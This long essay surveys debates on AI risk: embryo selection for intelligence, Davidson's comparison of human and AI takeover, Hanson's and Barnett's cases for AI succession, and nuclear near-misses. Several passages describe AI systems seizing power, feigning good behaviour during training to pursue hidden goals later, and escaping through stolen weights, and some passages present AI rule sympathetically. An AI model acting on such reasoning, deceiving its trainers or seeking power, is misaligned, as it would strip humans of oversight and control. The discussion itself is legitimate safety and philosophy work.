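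Enhanced people might put much of their added intelligence into AI research. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas with huge computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find and regulate Red research because it needs large data centres, but people can do Blue research with ordinary computers and conversation. Enhancement would also speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a shutdown enforced only at data centres would miss the research that enhanced people were best at.

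Red research would also gain through recruitment, because AI companies could offer enhanced people money and status. Children who grew up hearing warnings about AI would also see how much AI researchers earned. Companies might speed up their work before the enhanced generation arrived, for fear that it would replace or stop them.

Regulation might fall behind at the same time. Politicians need time to understand a danger and negotiate a response, and most of them would be unenhanced adults. A moderate advantage for researchers could have a large effect if it let them evade the rules altogether, as tax evaders and film pirates often do.

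Enhancement might help alignment research less than the rest of AI research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new training method often combines well with older ones. In alignment, researchers may need to understand most of the known obstacles before they can do anything useful, and the most important problems may not appear until a dangerous system exists. Enhancement could fail to help even if it sped up both fields equally. If dangerous AI was 20 years away and a solution to alignment was 40 years away, doubling the speed of both would shorten these times to 10 and 20 years. The solution would still arrive too late, and governments would have less time to intervene.

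The broadest objection is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be very dangerous unless they also gained an adult's self-control. A reader of the essay noted that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks from AI. He concluded that intelligence contributes surprisingly little to good strategy. Benson-Tilsen replied that the question most likely to change his mind was probably how strategically competent people would be after large-scale enhancement. A later section discusses whether more intelligent people reason better about such matters.

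His first essay has a general answer to these objections. If society turns extra intelligence into extra danger, that is itself a very hard problem, and solving it may take more intelligence. This may be true in the long run, but it doesn't show that the solution would come before the disaster. The two essays also differ on where new ideas are needed. One argues that extra brainpower would favour safety because safety needs more ideas, while the other suggests that AI itself still needs new ideas. If present methods can already produce superintelligence, enhancement would do less to speed up the danger, but it would also have less time to help.

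### How much embryo selection could add

Both essays are about "strong" amplification, which Benson-Tilsen describes as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, far more than any existing method achieves. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to a level that about one person in 44 now reaches, and a gain of 50 to a level reached by about one in 2,300.

The method nearest to practical use is embryo selection. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, predicts a trait for each. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score for IQ, compared with choosing one at random, is roughly:

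15 × √(R²/2) × i(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains among unrelated people, and the formula halves it because siblings share so many genes. i(n) is the expected highest value of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 15 × 0.224 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

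| Variation explained (R²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%, and few couples produce close to a hundred. Better prediction helps, but the gain grows with the square root of the variance a score explains, so a score that explains four times as much variance only doubles the gain.

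Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from different assumptions about R². *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which matches the bottom row of the table. The figure assumes a far better predictor than anyone had then or has now. Even so, the paper expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumed that common genetic variants could explain 33% of the variance, and calculated an upper limit of about 9 points for ten embryos.

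Estimates based on real predictors are lower. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Karavani and colleagues, found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, but the result for any particular child was very uncertain. The researchers also tested predictions of height, which are more accurate than predictions of IQ, in 28 large families with adult children. The child predicted to be tallest was actually the tallest in only seven of them, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

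Predictors have improved since. By 2026 one company had reported a score that explained 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test. Some of that accuracy disappears when researchers compare siblings, as parents choosing between embryos must do. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a score can pick up genes that are merely common in well-off families, which don't help distinguish between one couple's embryos. Using the accuracy among siblings, the company's figures imply a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, or a little over 7 after correcting for the inaccuracy of the short test. The company kept its scoring method secret, so outsiders can't check the main result. The score was also noticeably less accurate for people of African or East Asian ancestry.

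A more sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulated 100,000 families and also found a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, using its estimate of the best predictor this kind of genetic study could produce. It compared this gain with the roughly 8 points by which one person's score can differ between two tests. A family might therefore never notice the gain, though it could still be real on average. There is little evidence from children. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 medical review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and says that most of the data come from models. A 2026 study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, advised against using such screening on its own as a routine way to choose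 embryos.

Small average gains could still matter at the top of the range. If every child gained 5 IQ points and nothing else changed, the number of people above 145 would nearly triple, but if only one birth in a hundred involved selection, it would rise by less than 2%. Removing lead from the environment may be a far cheaper way to raise the average. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's forum post *New cause area* put the cost at less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be excellent, but he wants more people of exceptional ability, and societies can remove lead only once.

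Ordinary embryo selection can't produce strong amplification. Even if a score explained 33% of the variation, a couple would need more than a million embryos to expect a gain of 30 points. A larger gain would need something like iterated embryo selection, in which scientists choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. Five rounds at 7 points each would add 35 points, but later rounds would probably add less because the embryos would become more alike. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

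Scientists might instead edit many genes in one embryo. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that this "may be quite a few years away". Drugs or brain implants for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no adult method has good evidence of a large effect. Implant developers also have to begin with slow and risky experiments, whereas geneticists can learn from the natural variation among living people.

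### The decades before it could help

A critic of *New cause area* estimated that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, and strong amplification isn't available yet. Benson-Tilsen guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could develop a strong genetic method in 5 to 10 years. Another reader thought that even a 20- or 30-point gain would more realistically take about 50 years. He expected regulators to allow larger changes only after a first, lightly modified generation had grown up healthy.

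Yudkowsky and Soares also want the enhanced researchers to have years or decades to do their research. On the most favourable of these estimates, the method would take five years to develop, the children would take twenty to grow up, and the research would take ten. That adds up to 35 years, and 50 or 60 seems at least as likely. Governments would have to keep AI development shut down all that time. If a shutdown had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 35 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50.

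Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause has to come first, but argues that it is wasted unless someone uses it to prepare a lasting solution. He thinks even a distant solution is worth speeding up. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is about 1%, so having a solution in 40 years instead of 50 prevents about 1% of the total risk. If the yearly chance is 5%, having it a decade earlier prevents about 5%. These estimates assume that enhancement would end the danger as soon as it was ready. They support spending some money on enhancement now, but also imply that it would come too late in most futures where AI is the threat.

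### Whether the same reasoning would make AI safe

Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that the same argument could apply to AI. Nobody fully understands the human brain, so if scientists can make a brain much more powerful and still trust it to keep its values, perhaps engineers could do the same with an AI that already behaves well. These readers also argue that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should fear people with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

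The usual reply is that behaving well is different from caring about people. An AI may give kind answers because training rewarded them, through a process that has nothing to do with kindness. Humans often fall short of their values, but many do care about others. Enhancement only has to preserve this concern, whereas AI developers have to create it and then find out whether they succeeded.

This is a good answer for small increases. Someone of average intelligence who gained 50 IQ points would have an IQ of 150, and plenty of people at that level live ordinary lives with ordinary values. It is less convincing for people smarter than von Neumann, since there are no known examples. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that society would be worse at teaching such people values, understanding what they were doing or noticing when they lied. Edited brain emulations or people with implants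 might differ even more from familiar minds. Enhancement would then face some of the same difficulties as AI alignment, though it would start from a better position.

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust alignment proposals from AI systems partly because people couldn't tell whether the proposals were sound. Most people couldn't judge a proposal from enhanced researchers either. They could test the researchers on other problems and see whether those who said they were certain turned out to be right. But a good record there would prove little about the researchers' honesty if they had something to gain from lying about alignment.

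### A power grab by the enhanced

If Anyone Builds It accepts that worrying about a power grab is "entirely reasonable." Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They consider this far more feasible than controlling a superintelligence with inhuman drives.

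A small group of gifted people would be easier to restrain than an AI because they couldn't copy themselves and would need food, money and other people's cooperation. But they would be building a superintelligence, and whoever built it might be able to decide whom it obeyed. The danger would therefore be greatest when they succeeded, and people clever enough to do that might also be able to hide their intentions. Benson-Tilsen adds that even without bad intentions, a close-knit first generation might share the same mistakes, and the public might trust them too much.

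Other people might treat the enhanced badly, or the enhanced might look down on everyone else. A critic of *New cause area* argued that whenever one group has seen another as genetically inferior, discrimination and atrocities have followed, and that people who develop a technology can't choose how dictators use it. Another critic wanted to fund moral enhancement alongside cognitive enhancement, and perhaps offer one for free only to people who accept the other. Benson-Tilsen opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and widely available. He expects enhanced children to vary so much, and to overlap so much with other children, that they wouldn't form a distinct class.

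The genetic route would probably need both wide access and a carefully chosen team. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will become an altruistic adult, or whether that adult will want to work on alignment, so an institution could choose trustworthy volunteers only after a large number of enhanced people had grown up. Those it turned away and those who never applied would be just as capable of working on AI somewhere else.

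## The view that AI rule need not be worse than human rule

The claim that slightly wrong values would ruin the future is a reason to prefer human control only if humans want nearly the same things. Joe Carlsmith asks whether they do in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If they don't, and small differences in values are that destructive, most people with enough power would threaten others much as a misaligned AI would.

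### Whether humans are safe from one another

Carlsmith has friends who would be content with some of the futures Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as endless repetition of one perfect experience or a life of pleasant illusions. If they still felt that way after careful thought, they would be "paperclippers" from Yudkowsky's point of view, agents who would turn the universe into something he finds as worthless as a heap of paperclips.

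People who agree about nearly everything in ordinary life could also want very different futures if they had enough power to shape them. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give to the same charities, but if they could rearrange the galaxies, the classical utilitarian would fill them with bliss and the negative utilitarian might leave them empty. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Selfishness makes the problem worse, since two complete egoists would each want the same resources for themselves.

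The usual reply is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough, because they have similar brains, bodies and upbringings. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He points out that Yudkowsky's own explanation of why AI values go wrong seems to apply to people too. Someone with a false belief about the world can correct it when their predictions fail. Unusual values don't make predictions fail in this way, so two people could each reflect until their values were perfectly consistent and still disagree. Humans start out much closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown how close they must be to converge. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith said he had still not heard an argument that humans would converge, and he called it an open question.

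Carlsmith thinks many humans would produce something far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe, and he doesn't conclude that everyone is a paperclipper. Taken to its end, the reasoning behind that conclusion would mean that each person could trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change what they want tomorrow. He also suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to be ruinous, small differences between humans and AI systems may not be either. That depends partly on which mistakes training produces. He cites Katja Grace, who observes that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but that programs trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

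Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining any agent as the unopposed ruler of everything. People have never had identical values, and they manage to live together partly because nobody has that much power. They leave a neighbour alone if he spends his weekends on a pointless hobby in his backyard, but they would step in if he tortured someone there. Carlsmith would like similar norms to govern relations between humans and AI systems. He warns that this is not much comfort if AI systems hold nearly all the power and care nothing for people, because people would then have nothing to bargain with. Having many such systems instead of one would not help much.

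One reader of the essay objected to the idea that adding powerful beings with different values always makes life worse for those already here. Population growth also shrinks each person's share of power, but few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The reader thought the same could hold for growth to 80 billion human-level agents, nine-tenths of them AI systems. He made an exception for AI systems that were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. This exception is large because it covers roughly what people who fear an AI takeover expect.

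### Davidson's case that a human takeover could be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI seizing the world for itself with a person or small group using AI to seize it. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the paper a rough research note.

Davidson's main reason is the difference in how human and AI minds are made. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped our ancestors reproduce, and people still often gain by behaving badly, because parents and police can't read thoughts or watch everyone all the time. AI developers can watch a system throughout its training, inspect some of its reasoning and reward only good behaviour. They will sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, but Davidson expects them to put far more effort into rewarding kindness and honesty than anyone does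 when raising a child. So he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does. He admits that developers can end up rewarding behaviour that only looks good, and that a superhuman system might earn rewards by fooling them.

Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AI to do evil deliberately. A human ruler might want enemies to suffer, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with peculiar goals might use up everything people need, but it would have no obvious reason to torture anyone. This matters most to people who think a future full of suffering would be worse than extinction.

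He also puts a lot of weight on competence. An AI that could seize the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should be less likely to make a catastrophic mistake about threats, binding commitments or the dangerous inventions that worry Bostrom. But he accepts that a human who followed AI advice could handle these matters equally well. A human who had taken over in this way would already own a very capable AI, so the difference is whether the ruler would listen to it.

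Davidson has doubts about his first argument, which extrapolates from systems trained mainly to be helpful, harmless and honest. Internet text is running out, and he expects future systems to learn mostly by completing automatically scored tasks, such as games, software projects and AI research. That training could make a system want to make progress every minute, dislike anything not strictly necessary for the task, and be averse to falling behind schedule. If a system with those drives took over, it might spend most of the future on something of almost no value to people.

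He still expects such systems to get some training in kindness, and so to create a good deal of value even if they wasted much of the future. Developers could improve the odds by changing the training exercises. For example, a programming system could practise in a simulated company, where its trainers could sometimes score it on how considerately it treated colleagues and customers.

### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

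A comparison of human and AI rule should be between the humans and the AIs that would seize power. The average human or AI might never do so, and comparing the averages can give the opposite result.

Suppose a score measures how good an agent's values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with a better average of 1, but a standard deviation of 3, because people know much less about what future AI systems will want. Suppose also that only agents scoring below −1 would seize power, which includes about 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems. These humans have an average score of about −1.5, and these AI systems an average of about −2.8. The AI systems that seize power would therefore have worse values on average than the humans who do, even though AI systems as a whole have the better average.

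This happens because the AI scores are widely spread. If their standard deviation were also 1, only about 2% of AI systems would score below −1, and those systems would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who score below −1.

Davidson draws a graph along these lines and then explains why he thinks the cut-off is in the wrong place. He believes that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and less on its long-term aims. An agent with excellent aims but no such respect might take over to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

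It is possible to adapt the example to this objection. Suppose the 16% of each group with the least respect for the rules seize power, and that respect for the rules is correlated with good values to some degree. The average scores of the rulers are then:

| Correlation between respect for rules and good values | Human rulers | AI rulers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
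| 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

With these invented numbers, AI rulers are better if the correlation is below about a third and worse if it is above. The correlation could also differ between the two groups. Davidson suspects that the people who would seize the world tend to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). If the correlation were 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AI systems, the averages would be about −0.9 for human rulers and −0.4 for AI rulers. But he also notes that many bad people behave badly to get something, so a human ruler who was secure and already had everything might treat others better.

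Nobody knows how strongly good aims and respect for rules are correlated in AI systems. If the same process produces both, a failure in one would be evidence of a failure in the other. But some alignment researchers think respect for rules is especially hard to instil in a capable agent, and if they are right, a system could have good aims without it.

### Strange goals, extinction and tyranny

Davidson doubts that AI systems will want anything truly alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AI systems both learn. A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong replied that this ignores much of the history of machine learning. Systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For example, one system that was supposed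 to recognise tumours learned to recognise rulers instead.

Another reader pointed out that this example doesn't contradict Davidson, since "find the ruler" is the wrong goal but one that anybody can understand. The first reader agreed that he had conflated two claims. He still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to express in human terms, but knew of no strong evidence for it. As evidence, the other reader noted that when researchers describe in words what part of a network does and replace that part with a program that follows the description, the network tends to stop working properly. So the descriptions leave something out, though what's missing may be details rather than alien purposes.

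A more basic objection was that good behaviour in training shows very little about what a highly capable system wants. A system that understands it is in training will behave well whatever its goals, so that it gets the chance to pursue them later. Davidson's comparison with evolution doesn't answer this objection, since the trainers would be rewarding kind and unkind systems alike. A reader on the page, Evan, thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. He expected developers to rely increasingly on rewarding results, which he thought would make alignment hard. Davidson's supporters replied that developers could still shape a system's values by choosing its training data.

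Several readers cared most about extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas a misaligned AI might kill everyone as a side effect of some other goal. A tyrant's subjects would still be alive, and things might improve if the tyrant died, changed his mind or had kinder children. One reader added that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, so a tyrant who wants to be loved or feared needs others to be alive.

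Others replied that these limits come from history, and no tyrant in history had superintelligent AI. Hitler needed other people to run his armies and factories. With machines doing that work, he might have killed nearly everyone, and he might have preferred AI companions to human ones. Such a tyrant could also ask the machines how to live forever and how to make his rule permanent. This weakens the claim that humanity can recover from tyranny, but human rule still differs somewhat from AI rule. A human ruler would have to change himself a great deal before death, persuasion and affection stopped mattering to him, and he might choose not to.

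The readers also disagreed about what a tyrant would do with distant space. One thought he would make life miserable near his palace but have no strong wishes about galaxies he could never visit, so most of the universe might go well. Another replied that a power-hungry ruler would send machines to convert those galaxies into energy reserves for himself. Neither had any evidence, and it is hard to imagine what evidence there could be.

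### What this means for alignment work

As one reader put it, the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to work on alignment is between the average world in which humans control advanced AI and the average world in which AI systems are in control, not between a human tyrant and an AI tyrant. The worlds under human control include some ruled by a tyrant, but also some where power remains widely shared.

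Suppose a world of shared human control is worth 100, an AI takeover 30 and a human takeover 10. Human-controlled worlds are then still better on average than an AI takeover, as long as fewer than about 78% of them end in human takeover. Davidson could therefore be right that human takeover is worse than AI takeover without giving anyone much reason to abandon alignment. The 78% depends on the invented values, and someone who expects a few people to end up controlling all advanced AI might well put the chance of human takeover that high.

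Another reader argued for an even narrower comparison, between worlds where alignment barely failed and worlds where it barely succeeded, because one more researcher is most likely to make a difference where alignment is nearly solved. An AI that was almost aligned would probably keep some human values, so success would gain less. But alignment work might also improve the AI systems in worlds where it fell short.

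One practical suggestion from the discussion was to better protect the files that contain an AI system, which would make it harder for people to steal the system and for the system to escape. This suggestion doesn't depend on which disaster is worse. The people most able to steal a powerful AI from a company are skilled, determined and willing to break the law, so they may be among the worst people to have it.

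### Strangers in the future

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people judge AI by a standard that their own descendants would fail. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at a rate that roughly tracked technology and the economy, and that within about a century technology and the economy will change more than 50 times as fast as now. If so, people alive today could soon share the world with more powerful humans whose values are very different from theirs.

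Hanson accepts that his default future differs from what he calls the most dramatic fear about AI, in which one system suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. The default future is slower and involves a whole society, which might let older people live off their savings in peace. But he warns that this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does today. He argues that people who fear only the AI scenario must believe human descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, and he asks how sure they are of that. A reader replied that the death of every human was an important difference between the two scenarios, and that Hanson had hardly mentioned it.

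*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Hanson summarises part of their case as the claim that how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. He objects that reasoning this general would condemn almost any change in who people are.

Some critics question whether human values have changed as much as Hanson claims. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja asks him this, and he answers that they have, mentioning gender, family, work and religion. Carlsmith examines the argument more closely in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the present, at least if they had time to think about it.

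Hanson suggests that people today should be glad the Greeks didn't fix the values of everyone who came after them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad that history led to their own values, and even beings who loved suffering would be. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of today's values after reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, locking it in would have been a mistake by his own standards.

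But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might have rejected the modern world even after long thought, and people today should expect to feel the same about the distant future. Carlsmith notes that this would seem to be a reason to exert more control over the future, not less. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly argues that earlier people never endorsed the drift away from their values. So Hanson has shown that human descendants might also be a problem, but that doesn't make the AI version acceptable.

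### Which AI systems would be good successors

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when it would be reasonable to hand the universe to an AI that didn't share human goals. He called an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He guessed that what unaligned AIs would do with the universe might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but he was so unsure that he thought further work could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If extinction has no value, a good successor must achieve about 90% of the value an aligned AI would, so by his guess the typical unaligned AI falls well short.

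Christiano thinks many people picture AI systems as humanity's children, who will spread through space making some strange kind of art. He considers it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximizing something like profit. He also argues that an AI whose feelings deserve consideration wouldn't necessarily make good decisions about the universe, though sympathetic people tend to confuse the two questions. Companies will be able to build AI systems that are very good at winning sympathy, and anyone who objected to handing these systems control might then look like a monster.

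Christiano does think that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors, and gives a strange example. Researchers could simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then show its members the real world and let them take charge. If every civilisation did this instead of gambling on its own AI, they would in effect be exchanging planets, and all would avoid a 10% risk of extinction. To stop ruthless civilisations from taking advantage, the researchers would first test whether the simulated one would make the same offer to others. A reader doubted that humans could predict the behaviour of aliens any better than they can align an AI. Christiano uses the scheme to argue that a mind need not be aligned with humans to deserve their trust, and doesn't recommend it as a way to build AI. He sees a good unaligned successor as a plan B, and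 still strongly prefers an aligned AI because it would leave people free to think longer before they gave up control.

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers the value of alignment under three moral views. Someone who cares about people alive now should want it, because aligned AI systems would help rather than kill them. So should someone who cares about the survival of the human species. But a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, may have little reason to care. AI systems with unusual goals could be as happy when they achieve them as humans are when they achieve theirs. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and a machine's desire for a paperclip, if both enjoy getting what they want.

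The obvious objection is that machines may be unable to enjoy anything, but Barnett expects consciousness to arise naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. It seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, and many leading theories explain it by types of information processing that computers could also perform. He also doubts that humans would fill the universe with happy beings if they kept control. Few people are total utilitarians, and most of the conscious beings that humans create are animals raised for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families.

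This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human control would maximize welfare. It is weaker as a defence of AI rule, because it assumes that unaligned systems would be conscious and that their lives would go well. If a system built billions of worker programs without caring whether they suffered, total welfare could be far below zero. Barnett claims only that alignment could be good or bad on the utilitarian view, and that he sees no strong reason to favour either answer.

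Barnett rejects the wish to preserve the human species for its own sake as a form of discrimination. Someone with that wish might delay a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. This would be terrible for people alive today, because it would save 80 million of them in expectation (one percent of 8 billion) while billions died of old age. A defender of the species could answer that the calculation leaves out every human who would be born later, and that losing all of them is much of what makes extinction terrible. Barnett thinks AI systems could take their place. Most of his disagreement with other people is therefore about whether the happiness of machines would make up for the absence of humans.

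Some people would welcome rule by AI. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" and thought parents should be proud to step aside for them. More recently, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training by trial, error and reward, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. The podcast The Trajectory has a series called Worthy Successor about what kinds of posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. The title implies that some successors would be unworthy and that someone has to tell them apart. Moravec's comparison with children has the weakness that Christiano described. Unlike AI, children inherit their parents' genes and grow up in their homes, so parents know a good deal about what they will be like.

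A reader of Carlsmith compared the question to a Neanderthal asking whether Neanderthals would still be around today. They died out, but the reader didn't think history had gone badly as a result, because other beings who care about welfare took their place. This comparison comforts mainly the descendants of the winners, and Carlsmith found the same problem with Hanson's test.

### Handover and seizure

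Many of these arguments change if the AI gains power peacefully. Davidson compares a seizure of power by humans with one by AI, and whoever seizes the world has shown contempt for the people in it. An AI that received power lawfully would not have shown this contempt, just as winning an election reveals less about a politician's character than leading a coup does. The reason to expect unusually bad rulers would mostly disappear, but the ordinary uncertainty about AI systems' goals would remain.

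In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson expects AI to gain power lawfully. Many competing organisations would supply AI systems, customers would reject the ones that misbehave, and AI systems would gradually grow wealthier because they are more productive or more patient than people. Humans who owned shares, land or computers could live comfortably. For everyone else, he suggests insurance that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. Humans would lose their central place in civilisation under the same rules that now decide which humans hold it.

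He also considers a "grabby" revolution, in which AI systems and their allies seize other people's property and most humans die. He thinks this is unlikely because any group that abandoned the rules would have to fear that the next group would do the same to it. By this reasoning, working adults don't rob pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves. An AI doesn't expect to become human, however, and Carlsmith objects that such incentives may not protect people once AI systems have most of the force.

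Much depends on whether the AI systems would act together. A reader of Carlsmith defended Hanson by comparing AI systems to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else in a fight but have never thought of themselves as one side. An AI system that had to recruit others to a conspiracy would risk exposure each time. Another reader answered that this argument assumes many of the systems are reliably aligned. If none are, people could lose even if the systems didn't unite.

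The decline of the English aristocracy, which Barnett uses as a comparison, was also peaceful. But the aristocrats remained citizens of a country governed by people much like themselves, and their children could become industrialists. Humans displaced by AI systems could not join the new ruling class unless they became something like brain emulations. The example shows that a ruling group can decline without disaster, but not that an entire species could.

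### The objection from self-government

Hanson observes that many critics would reject a future run by AI even if the AI systems had earned their position fairly. These critics could accept that AI would govern well and still argue that people have a right to make their own decisions, including poor ones. They could say that an adult whose guardian chose his job, home and friends would have lost something important, even if every choice was excellent. Peoples under colonial rule demanded independence without first having to prove that they would govern better.

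This objection counts against human rulers too. Under a dictator or a small enhanced elite, nearly everyone would be governed by someone else, and it would be little consolation that the ruler was human. So the objection is a reason to prefer shared power to rule by any one ruler or small group, human or AI. It is weaker when applied to each person's individual influence. One voter among hundreds of millions already has almost none, and might reasonably give it up for good government. But voters would also lose their collective ability to remove a ruler.

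A peaceful handover could satisfy the objection if people freely agreed to it, but those who agreed would be deciding for everyone born later. Carlsmith discusses a similar worry in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation so powerful that it could choose the values of all its descendants, and called the few people who made the choice "conditioners". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those machines would be used. Carlsmith points out that even a worldwide vote would include only a tiny share of the people it affected. Anyone who objects to AI rule on these grounds should also object to a decision to keep humans in charge forever, or to build an AI that permanently enforces present human values, since most of the people affected would have no say in those decisions either.

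AI systems might also have a claim to self-government. Hanson thinks it would be foolish to enslave machines that could resent it, and cheap to free them, since they would multiply until their wages barely covered their running costs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that developers who create systems that deserve moral consideration will find it extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the systems. Giving AI systems votes would be a problem because a program can make a million copies of itself. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win every election.

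One reader of Davidson's note suggested a compromise in which an AI would serve as a guardian within a world government for a fixed term. When the term ended, people could renew it, choose a different system or do without one. Another reader thought the guardian would have an advantage over human leaders because engineers could keep it exactly as it was when appointed, so power could not corrupt it. This arrangement would answer most of the objection from self-government, as long as the term did end. To ensure that, people would have to keep enough knowledge to judge the guardian's work, enough skill to govern without it, and enough force to remove it if it refused to leave.

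## How well dangerous technologies have been managed so far

Letting AI direct the future looks more attractive if humans have managed dangerous technologies badly. People who study existential risk disagree about how bad the record is, even when they accept the same facts. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes this disagreement over nuclear weapons in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). Some people emphasize the near-misses and reckless decisions, and they tend to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%. Others emphasize that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and they tend to put the risk at 1–10%.

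Shlegeris leans towards the first camp but offers a strong argument for the second. Anyone who bet at the end of 1945 that no country would use a nuclear weapon in war over the next fifty years would have won. He replies that he would have won most bets about how countries would behave, such as whether one would build a doomsday machine. The Soviet Union came close with a system nicknamed the "dead hand", which was designed to launch Soviet missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

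The outcome matters most, but we can observe only one history, while there is a lot of evidence about how governments and companies behaved. For each technology, it therefore helps to ask what people knew about the danger, who could act, what they did and how much they owed to luck.

### Nuclear weapons

After August 1945 everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and only a few governments could build them. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, disputes the common belief that the decades since show that nuclear deterrence works. It describes 13 occasions when someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Aghlani (2015), in an article with the same title, dates them all to between 1962 and 2002. The Taipei Times (2014) quotes the report's finding that individuals "saved the day" several times, often by disobeying protocol.

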